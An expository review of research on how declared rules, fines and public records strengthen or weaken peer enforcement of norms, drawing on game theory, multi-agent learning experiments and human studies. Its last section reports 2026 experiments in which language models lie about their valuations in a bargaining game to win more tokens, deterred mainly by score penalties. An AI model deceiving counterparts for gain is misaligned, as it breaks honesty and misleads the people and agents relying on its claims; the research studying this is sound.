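Even when B knows that a delivery to A was wrongful, B needs a further reason to join a boycott, because it would lose a useful purchase and neither customer in the model cares what happens to the other. Hadfield and Weingast argue that B joins to protect itself later. By boycotting, B shows the seller and A that it finds the rules worth enforcing, which deters the seller from breaking them when dealing with B.

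This works only if the rules condemn enough of the acts that B considers cheating. Let *r* be the share of those acts that the rules condemn. Suppose a proper delivery is worth 20 to a customer and a bad one nothing, and an undeterred seller cheats each customer in one period out of four. The customer then earns an average of 0.75 × 20 − 11 = 4 per period. If the seller avoids everything the rules condemn, this average rises to 4 + 5*r*.

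A boycott costs B one period's earnings of 4 and brings it an extra 5*r* in every later period. If B also values each period at 80 per cent of the one before, all later periods together are worth four times the present one. B therefore joins if 20*r* exceeds 4, which means that the rules have to condemn more than a fifth of what B considers cheating. In general, B joins if

*r* > (1 − *δ*)/*δ* × [(1 − *θ*)*V* − *P*] / (*θV*),

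where *δ* is the value of the next period relative to this one, *θ* is the chance of being cheated, *V* is the value of a proper delivery and *P* is the price. Patient customers and customers who often suffer from cheating accept rules that fit their own standards less well.

Starting a boycott is harder than joining one. To start one, A has to boycott alone in the first period, announce which rules it is applying, and continue in the second period while B joins. A gives up 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 in present value by doing this. If A believes that B will join with probability *p*, the expected benefit is 16*pr*.

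| A's belief that B will join | Share of cheating the rules must condemn for A to start |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 45% or less | A never starts |

Once the boycotts have begun, the customers' beliefs sustain them. If a customer ignores a wrongful delivery, the others conclude that the rules no longer serve that customer, and nobody expects another joint boycott. A customer that misses one boycott therefore loses its protection in all later periods.

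Hadfield and Weingast use these conditions to explain several familiar features of law. The rules must cover both customers' situations, or one of them has no reason to take part. They must give a single clear answer, which may be why most established legal systems have one supreme court. The institution should be neutral, and customers should be able to explain their circumstances to it, since it cannot know their private standards in advance. The rules must stay stable for longer than the seller needs to plan its next delivery, because a customer gives up money now for protection far into the future.

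The proof shows that such an arrangement can sustain itself, but not how customers would come to choose the same rules. It also depends on full participation. If a boycott needed 100 customers and each joined independently with 99 per cent probability, all of them would join only 37 per cent of the time. A large society would need penalties that still work when some members do not join. The model also starts without a social norm, so it shows how an authority can make peer enforcement possible, which is not quite the same as strengthening an existing norm.

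### Rules against harmless acts

In the model, a customer's decision depends on whether it expects others to punish. This is hard to judge when serious offences are rare. In 2019 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that pointless rules can help, because they reveal whether enforcers are active. For example, people break a rule about hats more often than they commit theft, so a newcomer has more chances to see whether others punish violations.

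Suppose a community has a trivial rule about which hats people may wear. Active enforcers punish four in five violations, inactive ones punish none, and a newcomer thinks its neighbours are equally likely to be either. After the newcomer sees one violation go unpunished, its belief that the neighbours are active falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6. After a second, it falls to 1 in 26. The newcomer has learned not to rely on its neighbours without anyone suffering a serious offence. If the neighbours do punish people for wearing the wrong hat, the newcomer has some reason to expect that they would punish a thief too.

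Pointless rules may also give enforcers practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested this with agents that learn from raw images by trial and error. Each population had 12 agents, and eight at a time gathered berries. A berry was worth 4 points, but 100 steps after an agent ate a pink one, the value of further berries fell to 1. This delay made it hard for an agent to tell which berry had poisoned it.

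Any agent could fire a beam that took 20 points from itself and 35 from its target. In two of the three conditions, eating a forbidden berry marked the agent with a colour change that the others could see but it could not. Anyone who hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official "law speaker" could declare an act unlawful but citizens did all the enforcing.

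Without any rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. When only the poisonous berry was forbidden, they learned to avoid it, and the group eventually earned more despite the losses from punishment. When a harmless berry was forbidden as well, the agents learned faster. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages, and the groups with the extra rule earned significantly more than those with one rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth stage is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

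This happens because enforcement skills transfer from one rule to another, while agents have to learn to comply with each rule separately. An agent chases and hits a marked neighbour in the same way whichever berry the neighbour ate. With two forbidden berries, agents have more offenders to practise on, and once they punish quickly and reliably, offenders can more easily work out what they did wrong.

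Tests of individual agents supported this account. Köster and colleagues placed each agent alone in a room with a single object. Agents trained with the extra rule learned sooner to attack a marked agent and to avoid a poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations with one rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With two rules, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance.

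The environment rewarded agents for every correct punishment, so the experiment does not test whether they would punish at a loss to themselves for the sake of future protection, as the customers in Hadfield and Weingast's model do. The benefit of the pointless rule was temporary, because groups with only one rule caught up later.

### Making the rule visible

Köster and colleagues hid their classification in the reward system, so agents had to discover it through what they gained and lost by punishing. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) displayed theirs to the agents. Sixteen agents shared a field where they could plant berries of three colours. Half preferred red berries and half green, and an agent earned 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster the more one colour dominated, so the agents benefited from planting the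 same colour. But planting itself earned nothing, which tempted each agent to leave the work to others.

An "altar" in the middle of the field showed a red berry. An agent that stepped on it kept this image in memory. When one agent hit another, the target lost 10 points. The attacker gained 10 if the target had not planted red, but lost 10 if it had. A second version kept the same gains and losses but had no altar. In a third, attackers neither gained nor lost points.

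Without payments, the agents never settled on a colour. In both other versions, red took over more than 95 per cent of the field, but agents with the altar reached that level sooner and earned more from berries after subtracting the penalties they received. They also kept punishing free-riders, while agents with the hidden rule largely stopped. Because the payments were identical, this comparison isolates the effect of making the rule visible. Trivedi and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each version, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

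Paying peers to punish may work less well among people. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, studied punishment by people whom the offence had not harmed. When these punishers were paid, the people they punished contributed less to others. Punishment normally shows offenders that others disapprove, but payment makes the punisher's motive unclear. The groups did not foresee this problem and offered rewards for severe punishment, which eroded cooperation. An authority that wants peers to enforce its rules may therefore do better to publish the rules than to pay peers for punishing. The learning agents could not react this way because they did not consider why another agent had hit them.

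### Learning from a public record of sanctions

Agents can also build a shared classification from one another's sanctions. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave every agent access to a record of all sanctions in the society. They suggest that self-driving cars could learn a city's driving customs from a similar record of when drivers honk.

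Each entry describes a situation in which one agent could have punished another and records whether it did. Leaving the other agent alone counts as approval. Each agent uses these entries to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish the conduct it sees. An agent that punishes someone receives a bonus if its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large if it does not. The designers have therefore given the agents a motive to punish as the group does, without anyone telling them which conduct is wrong.

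Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in 20 runs of a berry-planting game much like the one with the altar, and in ten runs of a game in which agents had to concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it. Agents with the classifier attacked each other about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in whom they attacked.

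In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with the full record. An authority could therefore help by keeping an accurate public record of what peers do, even if it issued no rules.

A record of sanctions also has a weakness that a written rule does not. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, because earnings otherwise rose early on and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody commits an offence, the record contains no new examples of its punishment, and the classifier may stop treating it as one. A published rule stays available even if nobody has broken it for years.

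### Punishment with and without a message

People in the laboratory also respond better to punishment when somebody tells them the norm. For *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) recruited 144 students in Valencia to play a public-goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four and could each contribute up to 20 tokens per round.

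The first and last ten rounds were the same for everyone. In rounds 11 to 20, a third of the groups could punish members, paying 1 token for every 3 taken from the target. Another third could only send messages saying how much members should contribute. The sender chose one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. The remaining groups could do both. The table gives the average contribution.

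| Rounds | Messages only | Punishment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8.33 | 6.25 | 8.23 |
| 16–20 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 14.46 |
| 21–30 | 5.05 | 3.75 | 9.08 |

Groups with both options contributed the most. Their members assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in the groups that could only punish. Their net earnings in rounds 11 to 20 were 31 per cent higher than with punishment alone.

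The groups that could only punish happened to start about 2 tokens lower, so some of the difference in contributions existed before the treatments began. Compared with the same groups' first ten rounds, contributions in rounds 16 to 20 were 6.2 tokens higher with both options, 4.4 higher with punishment alone and 1.6 higher with messages alone. The combination still did best, but its lead over punishment alone was smaller than in the table.

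Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that messages establish what the norm is and that punishment keeps it salient. Contributions declined in groups with messages alone, where members saw others ignore the norm without being punished. When groups had only punishment, members had to guess from their losses what the others wanted.

In a simulation, agents weighed self-interest against a drive to follow the norm, which grew stronger with the norm's salience. As among the students, cooperation lasted longest when agents had used both messages and punishment, although it declined faster than the students' cooperation after both became unavailable. Salience could therefore explain the students' behaviour, but other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

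Earlier experiments do not all agree. Noussair and Tucker found that combining fines with expressions of disapproval increased cooperation, but the cost of punishing reduced the groups' earnings. In a study by Janssen and colleagues, cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. Andrighetto and colleagues note that the messages in their experiment gave an amount and a reason, which conveys a norm more directly than a bad rating. Other players sent these messages, so the experiment shows the value of stating the norm but does not test whether an authority would state it better.

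### A signal that tells each agent what to do

An authority can sometimes coordinate agents so that nobody needs to punish. A traffic light shows red to one driver and green to another, and each is better off obeying if the other does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which agents receive statistically related signals and none gains by disobeying its own while the others follow theirs.

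*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) builds on earlier work by Morsky and Akçay to treat social norms in this way. In this theory, a norm prescribes what an agent should do after each signal and describes what the agent can expect others to do. The main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. The table gives one driver's payoff in a common version of the game.

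| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stops | 3 | 1 |
| Driver goes | 3.5 | 0 |

Without a signal, the drivers can reach a stable state if each stops at random two times in three. They then earn 2.33 on average, and both go in one encounter out of nine.

Now suppose that a light shows red to both drivers 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise shows green to one and red to the other. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red, so it earns 3.5 by going and 3 by stopping. A driver who sees red can't tell what the other sees, but there is a 4 in 7 chance that the other also sees red, so it earns an average of 2.14 by stopping and 2.00 by going. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light, the average payoff rises to 2.55, and the two never go at the same time.

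Both drivers do best when both stop, but with these payoffs they obey the signals only if the authority shows red to both less than half the time. If it did so 60 per cent of the time, a driver who saw red would be 75 per cent sure that the other had to stop too. Going would then earn 2.63 and stopping 2.50, so the driver would run the light.

This kind of authority cannot replace sanctions everywhere. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so no signal gives a player a reason to cooperate. In that case, peers need a classification they can use to decide whom to punish, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

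### When peers enforce a harmful rule

The main objection to this account of crowding in is that shared classifications and peer punishment stabilise harmful rules as readily as good ones, as when pricing algorithms punish competitors for lowering prices. Boyd and Richerson made the point in the title of their 1992 article, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

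In some of Vinitsky and colleagues' runs, the agents settled on blue berries, although half of them preferred red and half preferred green. If enough agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved. With the payoffs from the altar experiment, a field of red berries would earn the group an average of 1.5 points per berry, since half the agents value them at 2, while a field of blue berries would earn 1. But an agent that planted another colour risked punishment, and a field of any single colour regrew faster than a mixed one.

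Signals can stabilise a bad norm even without punishment. In Puelma Touzel's model, norms spread when their followers earn more than average. Most populations came to obey the traffic light when it often showed red to both drivers. When it did so less often, the opposite norm, going on red and stopping on green, could also become stable. If the light shows red to both drivers 10 per cent of the time, drivers who follow the opposite norm earn about 2.0 on average, because both go whenever both see red. They would earn 2.3 if they all obeyed the light, but no driver gains by being the first to switch.

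One reply is that peers will not enforce rules that do them no good. In the example with the seller, if the rules forbid none of the acts that B considers cheating, B gains nothing from a boycott and refuses to join. The threat of refusal protects only people whose help is needed. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third customer, a peasant, whose participation makes no difference to whether a boycott succeeds. The other two, members of an elite, can then maintain rules that ignore every wrong done to the peasant. The model also leaves out bans on acts that no customer minds, because it assumes that nobody would report such acts, so it cannot show whether peers would refuse to enforce a pointless or harmful ban.

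Another reply is that harmful rules should receive less support if people mainly punish selfishness. If they instead punish anyone who departs from the majority, they will defend any established rule. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) tested these explanations with a prisoner's dilemma in which players could pay to punish their partners, and it supports the selfishness explanation. This is encouraging, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is obvious which choice harms the other player. People may find it harder to recognise harm when a rule is customary or officially approved.

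The reply also does not apply to many artificial agents. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents punish whatever they expect the group to punish, and the newcomer in *Normative Modules* follows the chieftain whose instructions the residents enforce, whether or not they are sensible. Designers could give such agents a separate test of whether a rule causes harm. But an agent that used it would sometimes refuse to punish, which would make joint enforcement of good rules less certain too.

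An authority can also correct a bad rule deliberately, while a population stuck with a bad convention has to wait for enough members to change at once. If the altar in Trivedi and colleagues' study switched from blue to red, every agent that visited it would get the same new information. But customers in Hadfield and Weingast's model accept the losses from a boycott only because they expect the rules to last, so frequent rule changes give peers less reason to enforce them. Trivedi and colleagues kept the altar's colour fixed and proposed varying it in later work, so their results do not show how quickly peers would begin to enforce a corrected rule.

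## How imposed penalties can weaken emergent norms

Peers can enforce a rule more effectively once an authority has declared it, but the result may differ when the authority also starts to punish violations. An official penalty can weaken an existing norm in three ways:

- People treat the fine as a price, and paying it relieves them of guilt.
- Peers stop sanctioning violations because the authority now does so.
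- The law forbids what many people do, and people who break it themselves do not report others.

Each of these lowers a different term of the expected-cost rule. Under this rule, an agent complies if its gain from a violation is no greater than *pF* + *qS* + *c*, where *pF* is the expected fine, *qS* is the expected peer sanction and *c* is guilt. Suppose that 100 drivers would gain from speeding, by amounts spread evenly between €0 and €10. At first there is no fine. The authorities then introduce one of €100, which a speeding driver has a 1.5 per cent chance of paying.

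| Situation | Expected fine | Peer sanction | Guilt | Total | Drivers who comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | €0 | €3 | €2 | €5 | 50 |
| Fine, with no other change | €1.50 | €3 | €2 | €6.50 | 65 |
| Drivers treat the fine as a price | €1.50 | €3 | €0 | €4.50 | 45 |
| Other drivers leave enforcement to the police | €1.50 | €1 | €2 | €4.50 | 45 |
| Stricter limit that few drivers report | €0.50 | €3 | €2 | €5.50 | 55 |

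In the last row, the police depend on reports from law-abiding drivers. A stricter limit makes many of these drivers offenders, so the chance of a fine drops to 0.5 per cent. Compliance is still higher than without a fine, but lower than under a limit whose violations more drivers would report.

If any fine removes guilt, even a small one, then small fines reduce compliance the most. In this example, more drivers comply with a fine than without one only if it exceeds €133. Abolishing the fine may not restore the earlier level of compliance. If the guilt does not return, the total falls to €3 and only 30 drivers comply.

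### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that people treat fines as prices comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent was late. The parents' contract did not mention any consequences for lateness.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter earned in an hour. The centres added it to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had waited. After 12 weeks, they cancelled the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

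| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | Start of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled and stayed at the new level for the four weeks after the fine ended. Nothing similar happened in the other centres.

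One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour that they should not exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. But once the fine ended, waiting should have become a favour again. To explain why parents kept coming late, the researchers have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

The other explanation assumes that parents are entirely selfish. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a parent values a delay at 15 shekels and sees a 2 per cent chance that the centre will expel the child, which would cost the parent 1,000. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so the parent arrives on time. Once the fine is introduced, the parent infers that 10 shekels is the worst that can happen, and comes late. When the fine ends, the parent has still learned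 that the centre is lenient. This explanation accounts for the continued lateness in all four weeks after the fine was removed without any change in morals, but Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

Later evidence suggests that the effect depends on the setting. In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) presented day-care and income-tax scenarios to people in online surveys. In both scenarios, respondents said they would commit fewer violations under a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. There was very little sign that fines displaced social motives. These results do not support the idea that fines generally work as prices, but they do not refute the Haifa result either, because survey answers may differ from actual behaviour.

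### A weakly enforced limit on firewood

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) reports on a game about a shared forest, played by 112 villagers in three rural areas of Colombia in the same year as the Haifa study. They played in groups of eight. In each round, every player chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting firewood earned the player money but damaged everyone's water supply. A group earned the most if each member spent one month. Entirely selfish players would settle on six months each and earn about a quarter as much.

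The payoffs strongly rewarded selfishness. If the other seven players spent two months each, the eighth earned 776 points by spending eight months and 652 by spending three. By choosing three months instead of eight, that player earned 124 fewer points, but each of the others earned 71 more.

All groups first played at least eight rounds without talking. Five groups were then given a rule that no player should spend more than one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in each round, and the penalty was 100 points for every month above the limit. The expected penalty of 6.25 points per extra month was too low to make a selfish player obey, but it should have led that player to spend five months instead of six. The other nine groups had no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds.

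In the groups with the rule, the average number of months players spent fell from 4.32 before it took effect to 2.60 in the first three rounds under it, then rose to 4.13 in the last three. In the groups that could talk, the average fell from 4.39 to 3.53 and did not rise again.

Cardenas and colleagues also compared each player's choice with the one that would have earned that player most, given what the others did. Players in the five groups ended up 3.53 months below this selfish choice before the rule, but only 1.66 months below it by the end. One group had become more restrained, while the other four were just 0.39 months below the selfish choice, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rule was designed to help players, but it reduced these four groups' average earnings from 373 to 296 points per round.

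The result rests on few groups, and none of them kept playing without either the rule or conversation. Restraint had been stable before the rule, but it might have declined over time even without it. Players also could not punish one another, so the experiment shows a loss of restraint but cannot show peers giving up enforcement. Cardenas and colleagues do cite a related 1998 suggestion by Ostmann that outside control of a shared resource shifts responsibility to the regulator and frees individuals from their obligations to one another.

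### How often incentives crowd out or crowd in

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), the largest review of such experiments, covers 50 studies with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. It defines an incentive as crowding out social motives if it works less well than its effect on people's material interests would predict, even if it doesn't backfire.

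In a German experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, students contributed an average of 37 units to a common pool, although a selfish player would have contributed 25. The researchers then offered the highest contributor a bonus large enough to raise the selfish contribution to 50. If the students had remained as generous, they would have contributed 62 units, but they contributed 53. The bonus raised total contributions but crowded out most of the students' generosity, which fell from 12 units above the selfish level to 3, a drop that comparing only total contributions before and after the bonus would have missed.

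Crowding in appeared in 31 per cent of the 50 studies. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found crowding out more common, and attributed it to several causes that can occur together. In 49 per cent of the studies, the incentive may have made the situation seem like a market, where self-interest is appropriate. In 29 per cent, people may have inferred something unwelcome about the person who imposed it, and in 25 per cent they may have resented being controlled. These shares do not measure how often fines fail in ordinary life, because researchers chose games in which generosity matters, and incentives can crowd out social motives only where people already have them.

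Similar games in rural Colombia also produced the opposite result. In a 2004 study by Cardenas, villagers took 44 per cent less of a shared resource than selfish players would have taken. With a small fine, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players facing the same fine, so the fine strengthened their restraint. A larger fine had almost no additional effect. Cardenas concluded that the fine worked as a reminder of the common interest rather than as a cost. In another Colombian study, by Rodriguez-Sickert and colleagues, even a low fine kept cooperation from breaking down.

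Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that low fines can help because cooperative players no longer have to punish others by withdrawing their own cooperation. A decline in peer sanctioning is therefore not always harmful. When peers can punish others only by taking more firewood themselves, everyone benefits if the authority takes over.

A rule that people cannot break can also crowd out cooperation. Reeson and Tisdell required 98 Australian students to contribute a minimum amount to a common pool for four rounds. Contributions rose while the requirement was in force, but after it ended they were 20 per cent lower than before it began. The students could not have seen the requirement as a price, because they had no option to pay and contribute less.

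### When law-breakers cannot report one another

Authorities often learn of offences from other people. In 2014, tips led to the discovery of 42 per cent of the cases in a survey of workplace fraud, while law enforcement discovered 2 per cent. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite these figures and build a model in which a law fails when it turns people who would otherwise report offences into offenders themselves. The model does not assume that people feel guilt or a sense of obligation.

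The model can describe building firms that differ in how much risk they prefer to take, on a scale from 0 to 100:

1. Each firm chooses a level of risk before it knows which other firm it will work with.
2. It loses money if this level differs from the one it prefers, and also if it differs from its partner's, because firms with different standards find it hard to work together.
3. The law sets a maximum level of risk.
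4. Inspectors visit some pairs of firms. Otherwise, a firm can report its partner for exceeding the limit, but only if it obeys the limit itself. An offender that reported its partner would bring the authorities to its own door.
5. An offender that inspectors or its partner expose pays a fine and has to reduce its risk to the legal maximum.

A law-abiding firm in this model always reports an offending partner, because the correction brings the partner's standards closer to its own and reduces any harm from the partner's risk-taking. The chance of a fine therefore depends on how many firms obey. If inspectors visit 5 per cent of pairs and 80 per cent of firms obey, an offender faces an 81 per cent chance of a fine. If only 40 per cent obey, the chance is 43 per cent.

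The next table applies the model's equations to a large population of firms whose preferred levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100. There are no inspections, and a firm ignores any harm from its partner's risk-taking. Its loss is half the square of each difference, so working 20 points away from its preferred level adds 200 to its loss, the same amount as the fine.

| Highest risk the law allows | Firms that break the law |
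|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 35 | 34% |
| 30 | 41% |
| 25 | 47% |

A stricter limit is harder for every firm to obey, and those that prefer the most risk are the first to stop obeying. Firms that break the limit can no longer report others, which lowers the chance of a fine for everyone else and leads more firms to break it. When the limit falls from 40 to 30, the average risk that firms choose rises from 35 to 48. Even after reports force some offenders back to the limit, the average is 36, slightly higher than under the looser limit.

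The table shows the outcome with the most law-breaking, but universal compliance can also sustain itself at every limit. If all other firms obey, a lone offender's partner is certain to report it. The outcome depends on what firms expect of one another.

Higher fines reduce law-breaking in this model. With a limit of 30, raising the fine from 200 to 250 lowers the share of offenders from 41 to 38 per cent, and above about 323 everyone obeys. But after a small increase in the fine, the remaining offenders take slightly more risk, because the more moderate offenders start obeying and the rest adjust to partners who prefer more risk.

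The effect of a stricter law reverses if a firm suffers enough harm from its partner's risk-taking. The firm then obeys so that it can still report its partner.

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model of change over time, each generation of agents works with members of the previous one. An agent chooses its conduct once and keeps it for life, and older agents only have to obey the law that applied when they were young. If a new law is far stricter than current practice, an older agent will not report a young offender, because correcting the offender's conduct would leave the two with very different standards. Young agents foresee this, so all of them break the law in the first period. Some later agents obey, but law-breaking never disappears.

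The same strict law can achieve full compliance if it is introduced in small steps. Each new limit is close to what the previous generation does, so a young agent gives up little by obeying and still fits in with its partner. Behavior has then already shifted before the next limit arrives. Acemoglu and Jackson compare this to smoking bans, which began in public places such as restaurants and cinemas, later extended to offices, and changed what people considered acceptable as they spread.

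Acemoglu and Jackson's proof applies to agents who care a great deal about matching their partners and an authority that rarely detects offences itself. An abrupt law might succeed if the authority could enforce it without local help. They mention US civil rights laws as an example. Federal enforcement of these laws changed Southern norms that had seemed firmly established.

A strict law can also weaken other laws. If a ban on a minor drug turns half a neighbourhood into offenders, those people have reason to avoid the police when they witness a robbery.

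### Law as a signal of what others value

People may also comply because of what a violation would reveal about them. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole argue that rewards and punishments make it unclear why someone behaves well. If there is a fine for littering, a person who uses the bin may just be avoiding the fine.

The reputation a person gains by complying depends on how many others comply. Suppose seven residents care about clean streets to different degrees, scored 10, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 0, and those who care most stop littering first. Others judge each resident by the average score of the resident's group, either those who litter or those who don't.

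| Residents who comply | Average concern of those who comply | Average concern of those who litter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

When only one resident complies, complying earns honour. A fine that persuades a second resident to comply dilutes this honour, and the difference in reputation between compliers and offenders falls from 5.8 to 4.2. When five residents comply, a fine that persuades a sixth makes the last offender look worse, and the difference rises from 4.2 to 5.8. On this account, a penalty tends to crowd out good conduct when it is rare and crowd it in when it is already common.

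In *Laws and Norms* (2010, published in a journal in 2026), Bénabou and Tirole add that a law can reveal what a society values. Lawmakers may know more than any single resident about how much other people care. A new fine for littering could suggest that most residents object to litter, and a potential offender would then expect more disapproval. This raises the peer sanction in the expected-cost rule, which predicts crowding in. But residents might instead conclude that the authorities stepped in because too few people behave well voluntarily, which predicts crowding out.

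The effect of a penalty should depend on who chooses it. In a Swiss experiment by Tyran and Feld, a mild penalty had no significant effect on contributions to a common pool when the researchers imposed it, but compliance was much higher when the players had voted for it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that only the vote showed that other players disapproved of selfishness. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, German students entrusted money to a partner and could threaten a fine if the partner returned too little. Those who chose not to threaten a fine earned 50 per cent more than those who did. Declining to make the threat may have signalled trust, but because the students made this choice themselves, the third who declined may have differed from the rest in other ways.

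### Which effects can occur in artificial agents

A fine cannot remove a simple reward learner's guilt or sense of obligation, because the learner has neither and treats every penalty only as a loss of reward. A fine also leaves guilt intact in agents that have a built-in form of it, like the cars in Cha, unless their designers let an official penalty reduce it. In Villatoro and colleagues' model, penalties instead raise a norm's salience.

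The selfish explanation of the day-care result requires an agent that reasons about penalties it has not yet experienced, but not one that feels guilt. For example, a Bayesian learner that updates its beliefs about a hidden schedule of penalties might avoid violations because it believes they could lead to expulsion from a market. If it then receives a small fine for its first offence, it may conclude that expulsion is unlikely and offend more often. Basic Q-learning does not produce this effect, because the agent learns only from the rewards and penalties it receives.

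Even peers that are simple learners can stop sanctioning offenders. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by punishing an offender and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing an offence that would lose it 4. The expected benefit of punishing is 2 points, which exceeds the 1 point lost, so the agent learns to punish. If an official penalty then prevents 70 per cent of these offences by itself, the agent's punishment can make a difference only in the remaining 30 per cent. Its expected benefit falls to 0.6 points, less than the 1 point lost, and the agent learns to stop.

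The official penalty prevents 70 per cent of offences, whereas peers prevented only 50 per cent, so fewer offences occur while it lasts. The harm comes when the authority withdraws, because nobody punishes any longer and the agents have to discover by chance that punishing is worthwhile again. It is not known whether this happens in practice. The drop in vaccination under sanctions in Nest does not settle the question, because no vaccination norm existed there for sanctions to weaken.

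Designers can prevent this by rewarding agents for punishing their peers correctly, as Köster and colleagues did in their berry experiments, but the designers then have to keep supplying the rewards.

Acemoglu and Jackson's model applies most directly to artificial agents, because the agents in the model only compare payoffs. A trading program that loses money whenever a report leads to an audit of its own records will learn not to report. If a new rule puts most programs in violation, they may stop reporting just when the authority needs reports. A designer could exempt a reporter's own records from the audit, or log every transaction so that the authority does not need reports. Both remedies are harder to apply among people. However, logs help only if they show the relevant conduct, and an exemption could encourage offenders to report rivals in order to harm them.

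### Incentives and penalties for language models

Language models learned from human writing, so they might imitate how people react to fines and rewards. Experiments from 2026 tested whether incentives affect the models, and the results depended on the kind of incentive.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, tasks with short prefixes, such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a threat of punishment. Both kinds of prefix raised the models' self-reported motivation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models could choose between two tasks, they also chose the one with the promise or threat more often. But these prefixes did not consistently improve the models' work. Prefixes that called the task futile or meaningless made it worse, though one of them included the phrase "no point in trying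 hard", which a model could have taken as an instruction.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) based incentives on each model's own ranking of outcomes. Seven models first chose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it ranked highly or one it ranked low. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised.

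| Difference between the two prompts | Entry that the judges compared | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a highly ranked or a low-ranked outcome | Highly ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to make an effort | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause or no funding | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

Promising a reward made no detectable difference for any model on any task. A direct appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could recognise better work. The models had preferences but did not work harder to satisfy them. When a promised reward has no effect, it is hard to tell whether it displaces another motive. However, the models did worse work for harmful causes, which shows that a task's purpose can affect their conduct.

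A penalty deducted from a model's score works differently from a promise. In one of the six settings in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), two copies of a model bargained over 100 tokens. Each received tokens in proportion to how highly it claimed to value them, so exaggerating brought more tokens. The program deducted 0, 80 or 250 points for a false claim. At 80, the penalty just cancelled the gain from the most tempting lie, and at 250 every lie lost points.

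The size of the penalty influenced lying more than anything else the researchers varied, and about twice as much as instructions that prohibited or permitted manipulation. Higher penalties deterred lying in five of the six models, while a Llama model hardly responded. In another setting, six agents decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and the incentives existed only as statements in the prompt. There, the instructions had about three times the effect of the incentives.

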